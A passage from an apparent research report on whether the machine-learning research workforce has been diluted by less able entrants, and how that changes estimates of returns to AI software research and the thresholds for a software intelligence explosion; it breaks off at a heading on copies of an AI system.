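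Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, made this kind of comparison in five other fields, including engineering and the life sciences. The main analysis covers about 90,000 researchers in their first ten years of publishing. Between the cohorts of the late 1990s and those of the early 2010s, papers per person rose by 22% to 46%, depending on the field, and authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. But when Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person rose by only 8% in chemistry and materials science, fell by 9% in the life sciences, and barely changed in the other three fields.

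Leibel's main analysis includes only people who kept publishing for at least ten years. When Leibel lowered the requirement to five years, the evidence of falling output became stronger. One would expect this if some of the extra entrants were weaker and left early, though the two samples may differ in other ways. The study also measures how much people publish without assessing the quality of their work.

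For machine learning, the available evidence is indirect, and much of it describes papers and reviews rather than people.

### Acceptance rates

The share of submissions that NeurIPS accepts hardly changed between about 2014 and 2025, while the number of submissions grew more than elevenfold. The acceptance rate was typically 23.5% around 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*), 25.6% in 2021, and 24.5% in 2025 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*).

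We can infer little about quality from this stability, because a conference judges papers against each other. A conference that accepts the best 250 of 1,000 papers would still have accepted 250 if all of them had been 10% worse. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a credit system for reviewers, notes that most conferences guarantee authors of accepted papers a chance to present in person, so the size of the venue also limits how many papers they can accept.

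The acceptance rate also depends on the denominator. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, but authors withdrew 5,042 of them and only 13,763 reached a decision. It accepted 5,356 papers, or 27% of all submissions and 39% of those that reached a decision.

A comparison between groups in the same year is more informative. Of the fifth of 2026 submissions that had no author on the reviewing committee, ICLR rejected a quarter without a full review, and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers that had a committee member among their authors. If review scores follow a bell curve, that is a gap of about half a standard deviation between the average scores of the two groups. (ICLR's own figures don't quite fit together. A quarter of this group would be almost 1,000 papers, but ICLR reports only 779 rejections without review in total. The larger number may include submissions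 that ICLR didn't count as valid.)

The gap is larger than chance alone would produce. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference in which newcomers are as able as everyone else and reviewers make as many mistakes as they do at NeurIPS. After three rounds, authors with an accepted paper were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than authors without one, because acceptance depended so much on chance. The two groups' papers were almost equally good in the simulation. ICLR reviewers saw a clear difference in quality between the real groups' papers, so those groups must differ in ability, experience, or something else that affects papers.

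But a gap between newcomers and established researchers isn't evidence of dilution, because it would appear even in a field that had never grown. Committee members usually have a record of successful papers, while the newcomers include people who will soon give up. The gap would indicate dilution only if it had widened during the boom, and ICLR says that most conferences have not published data on such submissions.

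### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between those years. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
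| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Reviewing was about as unreliable in 2021 as in 2014. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

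If the boom had filled the committees with much weaker reviewers, one might expect more disagreement. However, agreement depends on the papers as well as the reviewers. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, the correlation between two committees with three reviewers each is

V / (V + E/3)

where V is the variance in the quality of papers and E is the variance of one reviewer's error. With V set to 1, an E of 2.45 gives the 2014 correlation of 0.55. If V and E both rose by half, the correlation would stay at 0.55. A conference could therefore receive many more obviously bad papers and use less reliable reviewers without any change in agreement.

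The experiments measure how far reviewers agree. Neither covers the surge in submissions since 2021, but both help to interpret other evidence. Random errors in reviewing make it nearly impossible to judge one researcher from one decision, though they largely cancel out in an average over thousands of papers. They also make groups look more alike than they are. With errors of this size, the gap of half a standard deviation in ICLR scores would correspond to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in the papers' underlying quality.

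### Is there a shortage of good reviewers?

According to *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on an experiment at ICML, the supply of qualified reviewers cannot keep up with the growth in submissions. But the total number of reviewers has roughly kept up. There were about 0.9 reviewers per submission both at NeurIPS in 2021 (more than 8,000 for 9,122 submissions) and at ICLR in 2026 (18,054 for 19,525).

The shortage is therefore mainly of experienced reviewers. Fast growth causes such a shortage even if newcomers are just as able, so it shows only that the field has grown quickly. If the number of researchers rises by 23% a year, at most 36% of them can have five or more years in the field, compared with at most 78% if it rises by 5% a year.

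If reviewers had become much less capable, their reviews might have become worse. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent decline in the quality of the median review at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing. The study measured how much information each review contained, whether the review suggested concrete improvements, and whether it tied its criticisms to specific parts of the paper.

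This is weak evidence against a large fall in reviewers' ability. The median can hold steady while the worst reviews deteriorate, and a detailed review can still be wrong. Kuznetsov and colleagues also left out reviews of withdrawn papers, which may have been different. Language models are good at producing long, specific, well-organised text, so they could raise a review's score without improving the reviewer's judgment.

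### Machine-written papers and reviews

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that language models had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at recent AI conferences. The share was highest near deadlines, which suggests that reviewers were short of time. It doesn't show that they were unable to judge the papers without a language model.

Arbuzov and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose by 42% in 2026, to 30,709, and *Rejoinder* attributes part of the growth at the main conferences to the use of AI in research. The organisers' complaints about invented references and near-identical papers fit this explanation, but they don't show how many papers AI mostly wrote, or whether newcomers submitted them.

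Even a clear fall in the quality of papers would not show that researchers had become less able. Suppose a researcher used to write one good paper a year and now uses a language model to write two, each two-thirds as good. The average paper is a third worse, but the researcher's total contribution has risen by a third. Language models can also hide weakness by letting someone who barely understands a subject submit a fluent paper about it.

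Authors who do almost no research are better left out of the headcount than treated as very weak researchers. Otherwise, a forecaster would mistake a change in how easy papers are to produce for a change in the research workforce.

### Did the boom attract abler people?

More competition for doctoral places could have raised the standard of new students, unless the extra applicants were all weak. The best evidence would be a measure of ability from before students applied, like the Danish test scores, but comparable figures for machine-learning programmes are hard to find. Applicants' publication lists are a poor substitute, because lists also get longer when more authors share each paper, as Leibel found in other fields. Even if doctoral students have become more able, the same may not be true of newer researchers overall, because many people who publish on machine learning are not doctoral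 students.

Researchers who move in from other disciplines could also raise the average. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* uses 1.5 million arXiv articles and finds that small teams of early-career researchers from very different backgrounds are common in a field's early stages. If the people who moved into machine learning were unusually able, their effect on the average was probably greatest early in the boom, before the field filled with people trained in it.

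By 2024, too few physicists and mathematicians were joining the field to make much difference to the average. In Li and colleagues' data, they were about 3,000 of that year's new computer science authors on arXiv. The total number of new authors a year later was about 131,000, so their share was probably around 2%. Suppose all other newcomers had an average ability of 0.7, compared with 1 for the people already in the field. The physicists and mathematicians would then have to average about 14 to bring the average for all newcomers up to 1. A few individuals may be that productive, but it is not plausible for the whole group.

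This calculation doesn't cover the best software engineers, who often have no earlier publications. If they publish at all, they look like beginners in the records. Many work at companies where they improve training methods and infrastructure without writing papers. A boom could plausibly raise average ability by attracting such engineers, but conference data would largely miss the effect.

### Crowding, compute and inexperience

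Average output per researcher can also fall because a field has become too large for its members to follow. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers rely on famous papers, and that when too many new ideas appear at once, they prevent one another from spreading.

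One of their measures is disruption. A paper scores above zero if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share with disruption above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
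| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column multiplies the share by the number of papers. A field that publishes 100 times as many papers has only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If we measured effective research input by the number of highly disruptive papers, and assumed that the number of researchers grew as fast as the total number of papers, the dilution factor κ would appear to be about 0.42. But crowding could produce this result even if every researcher were equally able.

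Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical engineering, the less-cited half of papers received 43.7% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, but just over 20% when it published 100,000. This alone can make a cohort that enters a crowded field look weaker than an earlier one.

Weaker newcomers might have caused these patterns, for example by relying more on famous papers. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tested whether the people or the field's size mattered more. The same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 0.1% when electrical engineering was ten times larger. In a separate comparison across authors, the field's current size had 16 to 30 times as much effect as its size when the author entered. Veterans and newcomers therefore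 seem to respond to crowding in much the same way.

This is good evidence that a change in people is not the main explanation for what authors cite, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of their own work. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they age, but size still had an effect after Chu and Evans adjusted for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers stabilised the list of most-cited papers about as much as 15 years of ageing did.

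If crowding leads people to overlook good ideas, it slows progress. But like duplication, this loss affects everyone's work and continues as long as the field grows, even if the newcomers are excellent.

Less computing power per person could also reduce output per person, especially outside the large companies. Suppose a researcher's output rises with the square root of the compute available. If the number of university researchers quadruples while their total compute doubles, each has half as much compute as before, and output per person falls by 29%. It is unclear how much of this has happened in machine learning, because publication records don't show how much compute each researcher had. Inside the large companies, compute per researcher could rise quickly enough to keep output per person steady or increase it, even while average ability falls.

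Inexperience probably lowers researchers' output more than the quality of their papers, at least in biomedicine. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu and colleagues compared papers by the same people at different points in their careers. Articles by first-time first authors drew 19 more citations than articles by first authors with more than 30 years of experience. The average article had 29.5 citations. But researchers with 21 to 25 years of experience published about 1.7 more papers a year than beginners. A field with many beginners may therefore produce fewer papers per person without producing worse ones. Newer machine-learning authors write fewer papers, perhaps partly because many of them do research only occasionally.

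### Weaker entrants tend to leave

Yu and colleagues also show why recent entrants look weaker than they will a few years later. They estimated a fixed level of "ability" for each author from citations to their articles, after allowing for experience, and averaged it over everyone still publishing at each career stage. Among last authors, who usually run the laboratory in biomedicine, the average rose from -8 citations in the first five years to +3 at the end of the career. This 11-citation rise is more than a third of what an average article receives. Because each person's estimated ability is fixed, the rise comes from weaker authors leaving or publishing less.

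In a growing field, recent entrants make up a larger share of researchers, and so do weaker researchers who have not yet left. Suppose half of each year's entrants have ability 1 and stay for 30 years, while the other half have ability 0.5 and leave after three.

| | Constant yearly intake | Intake growing by 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Less able people, as a share of the field | 9% | 33% |
| Average ability | 0.95 | 0.84 |

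The growing field's average is 12% lower, although each year's entrants are exactly as good as the previous year's. If the field stopped growing, the average would rise back to 0.95 as the weaker entrants left.

This kind of dilution pushes κ below 1 only while growth is speeding up, because that is when average ability falls. Once the field is growing at a steady 25% a year, average ability stays at 0.84 and effective input grows as fast as headcount, so κ is 1. When growth slows, average ability recovers and κ is above 1. A forecaster who measured κ during an acceleration and applied it to every later year would underestimate research input.

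Selective departure may be weaker in machine learning than in biomedicine. Bad luck also makes people leave. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with scientists who narrowly won one. On average, a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from that grant system within ten years. Another committee would reject about half of accepted machine-learning papers, so some able newcomers to the field probably also give up after bad luck.

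Publication records also don't show whether authors who stopped publishing gave up research or joined companies that keep their work private. If many of the stronger authors joined such companies, the average ability of published authors could fall while the average across all researchers stayed the same.

### How much dilution is plausible?

None of this evidence measures κ, so the table shows what different values would mean. NeurIPS submissions grew about fifteenfold between 2012 and 2025, and the number of machine-learning researchers may have grown by a similar amount. The table assumes fifteenfold growth and no change in the average ability of the original group.

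| κ | Average ability in 2025, as a share of its 2012 level | Average newcomer's ability, as a share of the original members' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 40% |
| 0.54 | 29% | 24% |

The value of 0.54 comes from Ekerdt and Wu's draft estimate for all US researchers. If it applied to machine learning, the average newcomer would be less than a quarter as able as the people who were already in the field in 2012. When headcount has grown this much, even a large fall in average ability leaves κ fairly close to 1.

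For the whole field, a κ between about 0.7 and 1 seems reasonable, though this is a judgment rather than an estimate. A κ above 1 would mean that newcomers are better on average than researchers active in 2012, which is hard to reconcile with the ICLR gap or the rapid growth in first-time authors.

Values below 0.7 would require newcomers to do less than 40% as much useful research as the original members. At ICLR, papers with no committee member among their authors were accepted roughly 38% as often as other papers, counting rejections without review. Such papers made up only a fifth of submissions, and many other newcomers co-authored the remaining papers. If acceptance fairly measured a paper's value, newcomers as a whole would therefore probably be above 40%.

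But acceptance doesn't distinguish a useful paper from one that changes the field. If most progress comes from a few outstanding papers, and newcomers write very few of them, κ could be lower than 0.7. It would also be lower if the count included everyone who has contributed to even one paper. However, crowding and inexperience make newcomers look less able than they are, so the true value could be close to 1.

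The evidence narrows the range much less for the frontier companies, because it mostly concerns people who submit papers to conferences, and the weakest results come from groups that these companies are least likely to hire from. If a company tripled its research staff, average ability would fall by 20% with a κ of 0.8 or rise by 25% with a κ of 1.2, and either is possible. Comparing each year's recruits by what they had achieved before they joined would help settle the question, but only the companies have complete hiring records.

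## How does dilution change estimates of the returns to AI research?

The returns to software research, r, are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Measuring input by headcount makes r too low if the number of researchers grows faster than the research they do, and too high if a boom draws in more able people.

The formula follows from the idea production function, with A now standing for software efficiency, or how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. With β = 1 − φ, efficiency grows at the rate g_A = Z^λ / A^β. If that rate is steady, then r = g_A / g_Z = λ/β, by the same reasoning as for the whole economy.

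Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division the naive method and consider it good enough for rough estimates. The method requires steady growth, under which cumulative research input grows at the same rate as yearly input. So r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative input doubles.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the computing power they run on stays fixed. Doubling their efficiency, A, lets twice as many copies run, so research input is proportional to A. Replacing Z with A in the formula for g_A makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ > β, which is equivalent to r > 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the institute's summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, derives the threshold this way.

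Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives a simpler version. In it, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same hardware can then run two systems, and four after the next doubling. Whether the doublings speed up or slow down depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each one rises.

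| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Physical limits would slow progress before then. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

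### The bias in an invented example

Suppose software efficiency grows by 0.40 a year in logs (about 49%) and headcount by 0.50 (about 65%). Log growth rates are convenient because they can be added together. The table shows r for three assumptions about average ability.

| Yearly change in average ability | Growth of effective input | κ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Falls by 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.14 |
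| Rises by 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

If ability falls by 0.15 each year, r rises from below the threshold to above it, even though the software and the headcount are unchanged. In general, the corrected r is the headcount-based r divided by κ, so a headcount-based estimate of 0.80 crosses the threshold if κ is below 0.8.

Only a continuing fall in ability has this effect, so r needs no correction for years in which the average is steady.

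The estimate corrected for dilution is the relevant one for AI systems that do research. When a company doubles the number of copies of an AI system, the new copies are as able as the old ones, so effective input doubles. The copies may still duplicate each other's work, as human researchers do. An estimate based on headcount can't separate dilution from duplication, because both lower the estimated λ. An analyst who attributes the effect of dilution to duplication will therefore underestimate the gain from adding AI researchers.

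All this treats research input as a sum of abilities, so that enough weak researchers equal one strong one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) questions that assumption, arguing that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, no value of κ would fully correct the measure of input.

### Compute does part of the work

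AI researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. A common model sets research input equal to L^a × K^(1−a), where L is effective labour, K is compute for experiments and a is the weight on labour. Research input then grows at the average of the growth rates of L and K, weighted by a and 1−a.

Suppose labour and compute each have half the weight and compute grows by 0.90 a year. The other numbers are the same as before.

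| Yearly change in average ability | r, counting researchers only | r, counting researchers and compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Falls by 0.15 | 1.14 (43% higher) | 0.64 (12% higher) |
| Rises by 0.10 | 0.67 (17% lower) | 0.53 (7% lower) |

Dilution has less effect because compute accounts for most of the growth in research input, and buying more chips doesn't lower their average quality.

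The threshold for progress to speed up is also higher once AI does the research, because better software adds labour but no compute, so doubling efficiency less than doubles research input. Progress then speeds up only if a × r is above 1. If a is one half, r has to be above 2, and both 0.57 and 0.64 are well below that.

But growing compute softens the effect of dilution only if it increased the number of useful experiments researchers could run. Researchers may learn most from experiments nearly as large as the leading models, which have grown along with compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, makes this point about the most important experiments. If the number of useful experiments hasn't changed, all the growth in research input in the example comes from labour. That growth is 0.25 a year without dilution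 and 0.175 with it, so r is 1.6 without dilution and 2.3 with it. The correction is back to 43%, and the two values of r again lie on either side of the threshold, which is now 2.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

The weighted formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually holds research back however much labour there is.

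Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how much the companies increased compute per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. Their estimate of σ was 2.58 when they measured research compute directly, and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

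These results have opposite implications for dilution. If σ is 2.58, self-accelerating progress requires only that r be above 1, so correcting r for dilution could matter. If σ is close to zero, self-accelerating progress requires φ to be above 1, which would mean that progress could speed up even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. Dilution couldn't push φ above 1, because when efficiency grows steadily, φ is above 1 only if research input is shrinking, and adding weaker researchers doesn't shrink it unless they hinder others' work.

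Neither estimate is firm. In one robustness check, calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. They also assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whether the ratio changed over time matters more than its level, but the data can't show whether it did.

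Whitfill and Wu also count staff who do no research, and they treat all labour as equal in quality. If average ability fell, compute and pay per unit of ability both rose faster than compute and pay per employee. Correcting for this would move the estimate of 2.58 towards 1.

### The published estimates of r

None of the main estimates adjusts for researchers' ability.

| Estimate | Measure of research input | r | Adjusted for ability? |
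|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | No |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | Number of different authors | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | No |
| Epoch AI, reinforcement learning | Number of different authors | 1.6 | No |
| Epoch AI, linear programming | Number of different authors | 1.1 | No |
| Eth and Davidson, AI software | Mostly the estimates above, plus judgement | About 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware | No, but they mention it |
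| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | The vision estimate, plus judgement | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | No |

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and used the number of tests as research input. Because it counted tests instead of people, a larger and weaker group of contributors wouldn't automatically bias the estimate of r, but it would if the newcomers' ideas were worse and each test was therefore worth less. A falling success rate wouldn't prove that the newcomers' ideas were worse, because the rate would also fall if good ideas were running out.

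The chess estimate is the only one in the table that dilution could raise from below the threshold to above it. A κ of 0.83 would be enough to raise it to 1. But the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it couldn't rule out a value above the threshold even before adjusting for dilution.

Dilution affects the author-based estimates in full. The previous section estimated κ at roughly 0.7 to 1 for machine learning as a whole. Applying that range to computer vision gives an r between 1.4 and 2.0. The central estimate was already above the threshold of 1, and dilution raises it further. It would fall to 1 only if newcomers were able enough to make κ 1.4.

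Each author-based estimate also uses a single average growth rate of efficiency, because nobody has a detailed record of progress over time. The computer vision figures measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much data a system needs. But the threshold of 1 applies exactly only to the efficiency of running a system, which determines how many copies can work at once.

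Whole-economy estimates are much lower. Epoch AI gives Bloom and colleagues' value as about 0.32. Dividing that by 0.54, the κ from Ekerdt and Wu's draft, raises it only to about 0.6, so a large correction doesn't always change the answer.

Citing an earlier version of Ekerdt and Wu's paper, Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing research spending by wages may fail to correct for a marginal researcher who is less productive than the average one. Eth and Davidson likewise note that the average quality of vision researchers may have changed. They treat this as a reason for more uncertainty and don't say in which direction it would move r.

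They also compare the median improvement in the efficiency of algorithms in general, 28% a year, with growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4. Of all the estimates, this one has the most in common with Ekerdt and Wu's, since it counts American graduates over several decades. If ability among programmers fell by 1.2% a year, the rate Ekerdt and Wu's draft gives for all US researchers, r would be about 4.8. But many programmers do no research, so the count is a weak measure of research input.

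### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden adjust the vision estimate for several differences between past research and a future in which AI does the research on fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
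| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

To adjust for experimental compute, they lowered r from 4 to 3, a compromise between two cases. Labour has a weight of one half in their simulation. With that weight, r would have to fall to 2 if useful compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, but it wouldn't have to fall at all if the number of useful experiments hadn't grown.

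Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r does not adjust for researchers' ability. Their final value of 1.2 would be 1.5 with a κ of 0.8, and 1.0 with a κ of 1.2. They spread their probability evenly, on a log scale, between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. Dividing the whole range by κ makes that chance 68% if κ is 0.8 and 50% if κ is 1.2. These changes are upper limits on the effect, because the calculation assumes that compute contributed nothing to past growth in research input.

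### Do paper counts already adjust for ability?

Some later estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models measure research input by the number of published papers. Their central values are also above 1, but the ranges are wide. The argument for counting papers is that productive researchers publish more, so a paper count gives them more weight than a headcount does.

Counting papers accounts for dilution if all papers are equally valuable. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, and 100 newcomers who are half as able join them. If the newcomers each write one paper every two years, the yearly count rises from 100 to 150, which matches the growth in effective research input. If they each write one paper a year, but those papers are half as useful, the count rises to 200 and overstates that growth.

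At ICLR, submissions and authors have grown at nearly the same rate, so measuring research effort by papers instead of people would have left the estimated returns to research, r, almost unchanged. Either there was hardly any dilution, or it made papers less valuable, which a paper count can't detect.

Papers are also a product of research, so they are an awkward measure of research input. If ideas get harder to find, the same effort may yield fewer papers. Paper counts would then understate the growth in research input, and the estimate of r would be too high even if researchers' ability had not changed. Language models have the opposite effect, because a surge in submissions like the one at ICML in 2026 would make research input seem to jump and the estimate of r fall sharply. Patents pose a similar problem, and Erdil and colleagues note that researchers use them to measure output as well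 as input.

Paper counts also leave out most of the frontier companies' research. An estimate based on paper counts therefore attributes the companies' unpublished discoveries to growth in published research.

### Company data from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, propose measuring research input by averaging the growth of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants, each weighted by its share of spending. They collect existing figures for most of these inputs but found no data on compute for AI research assistants.

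The figures they collect allow a rough calculation of r for the frontier companies. Total staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and compute for experiments grew as fast as the stock of chips, research input roughly tripled each year, a log increase of about 1.10. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more widely.

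| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if κ for staff is 0.8 | r if κ is 1 | r if κ is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 3 times a year | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 10 times a year | 2.21 | 2.09 | 1.98 |

Changing κ by 0.2 moves r by only about 6%, because labour has a weight of one third. Uncertainty about whether staff doubled or tripled each year matters about as much as whether κ is 0.8 or 1.2. The estimate of efficiency growth matters far more. The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing, since the lower ones cover only the main phase of training, while 3.5 and 10 are estimates for all the methods used to build a model.

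The direction of the correction is also less certain for companies than for the whole field, because selective hiring may have raised the average ability of company staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers split by seniority and by type of work. Those numbers would help to exclude people who do no research, but they wouldn't measure ability, since recent graduates at one company could be more able than veterans at another.

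They also suggest dividing total research spending by an index of input prices instead. If the index uses average pay per employee, it hides dilution, as Ekerdt and Wu found in similar calculations for the US economy. An index that misses pay rises caused by companies bidding for the same people will also overstate the growth of research input.

Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration combines r with two other quantities: how much improvements in AI speed up research, and how much improvements in software raise AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and has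 been rising.

The required figure falls as r rises. A κ of 0.8 for staff would lower it from 15% to about 14%. The full 43% correction from the invented example would lower it to about 10%, still slightly above their estimate.

### Dilution and the other uncertainties

The next table compares the effect of dilution with some of the other choices that go into an estimate of r.

| Change in assumption | r is multiplied by |
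|---|---|
| κ of 0.7 instead of 1, counting researchers only | 1.43 |
| The same κ, with compute at half weight as in the example | 1.12 |
| Efficiency growth of 10 times a year instead of 3 | 2.1 |
| Counting gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2 |
| Counting improvements made after the main training run | 1.45 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 0.56 |

Statistical error is larger still. Even before any of these adjustments, the top of the range for computer vision is three times the bottom. The choice of whom to count can also change the result, because in a new field the number of people working on one narrow problem can grow much faster than the number in the wider field. More fundamentally, Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

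Compute also complicates these estimates because it grew alongside the number of researchers. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out, gains that analysts credit to better software may have come from rising compute or depended on it. If compute can't be replaced, the threshold for r is higher. With a weight of one third on labour, r would have to exceed 3, and no value in the table for the frontier companies is that high.

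Dilution adds little to the uncertainty, but it raises the estimate of r. Suppose the ranges of 0.8 to 2.4 for r in computer vision and 0.7 to 1 for κ each cover 90% of the probability, with a bell curve on a log scale. Combining them raises the central estimate of r from about 1.4 to 1.7, and the top of the range goes from 3 times the bottom to 3.2 times. If compute has half the weight, as in the invented example, the central estimate rises by only about 6%.

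## When do forecasts based on researcher counts go wrong?

A forecaster who ignores dilution can still make an accurate forecast, because doing so can cause two errors that cancel out. In the previous section's invented example, software efficiency grew by 0.40 a year in logs and headcount by 0.50, so the headcount-based r was 0.80. With a κ of 0.7, the true r was 1.14.

Now suppose hiring slows, so that headcount grows by 0.30 a year, and κ stays at 0.7. The forecaster multiplies 0.80 by 0.30 and predicts that efficiency will eventually grow by 0.24 a year. Someone who could measure ability perfectly would multiply 1.14 by 0.21, the growth of effective input, and get the same answer. If g_N is the growth rate of headcount:

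(κ × r) × g_N = r × (κ × g_N)

The forecaster's r is too low by the factor κ, and their figure for future research input is too high by the same factor, so the two errors cancel. The forecast therefore correctly estimates how much extra researchers add, even if the forecaster is wrong about why they add so little, perhaps blaming duplication.

The errors cancel only if future κ equals past κ. Otherwise, predicted growth equals actual growth times the ratio of past κ to future κ.

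| What happens after a past κ of 0.7 | Future κ | Predicted growth, as a share of actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution continues as before | 0.7 | 100% |
| Dilution ends | 1 | 70% |
| Newcomers raise the average | 1.2 | 58% |
| Dilution gets worse | 0.5 | 140% |

### Slower hiring, new recruits and job cuts

Once researchers stop growing as a share of the people who could do the work, dilution ends and headcount grows only as fast as that pool, say by 0.10 a year. With κ now at 1, efficiency eventually grows by 0.114 a year, but the forecaster predicts 0.08. After ten years at these rates, efficiency has risen 3.1-fold, not the 2.2-fold forecast. The forecaster still gets most of the change right, because slower hiring cuts growth from 0.40 to about 0.11.

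For a few years, κ may even rise above 1 as weaker recruits from the boom leave.

A field can also start to recruit people it used to overlook, such as graduates from another country. With a κ of 0.7, the forecaster expects a doubling of headcount to raise effective input by 62%. That is correct if the newcomers are 62% as able as the existing researchers. The forecast is too low if they are more able than that and too high if they are less able.

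Job cuts can reduce research input by less than the fall in headcount suggests. Suppose a company employs 20 people of ability 3 and 80 of ability 0.5, for an effective input of 100, and then keeps only its best 50. Its effective input falls to 75. A forecaster who applies a κ of 0.7 in reverse expects 62, and one who assumes that everyone is equally able expects 50. The company retains more than either forecast because it has seen these people work, which gives it better evidence of their ability than it had when it hired them.

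Departures have the opposite effect if a rival recruits the best people. If the 20 people of ability 3 leave, headcount falls by a fifth and effective input by 60%, but the forecaster expects a fall of only 14%.

### Copies of an AI system

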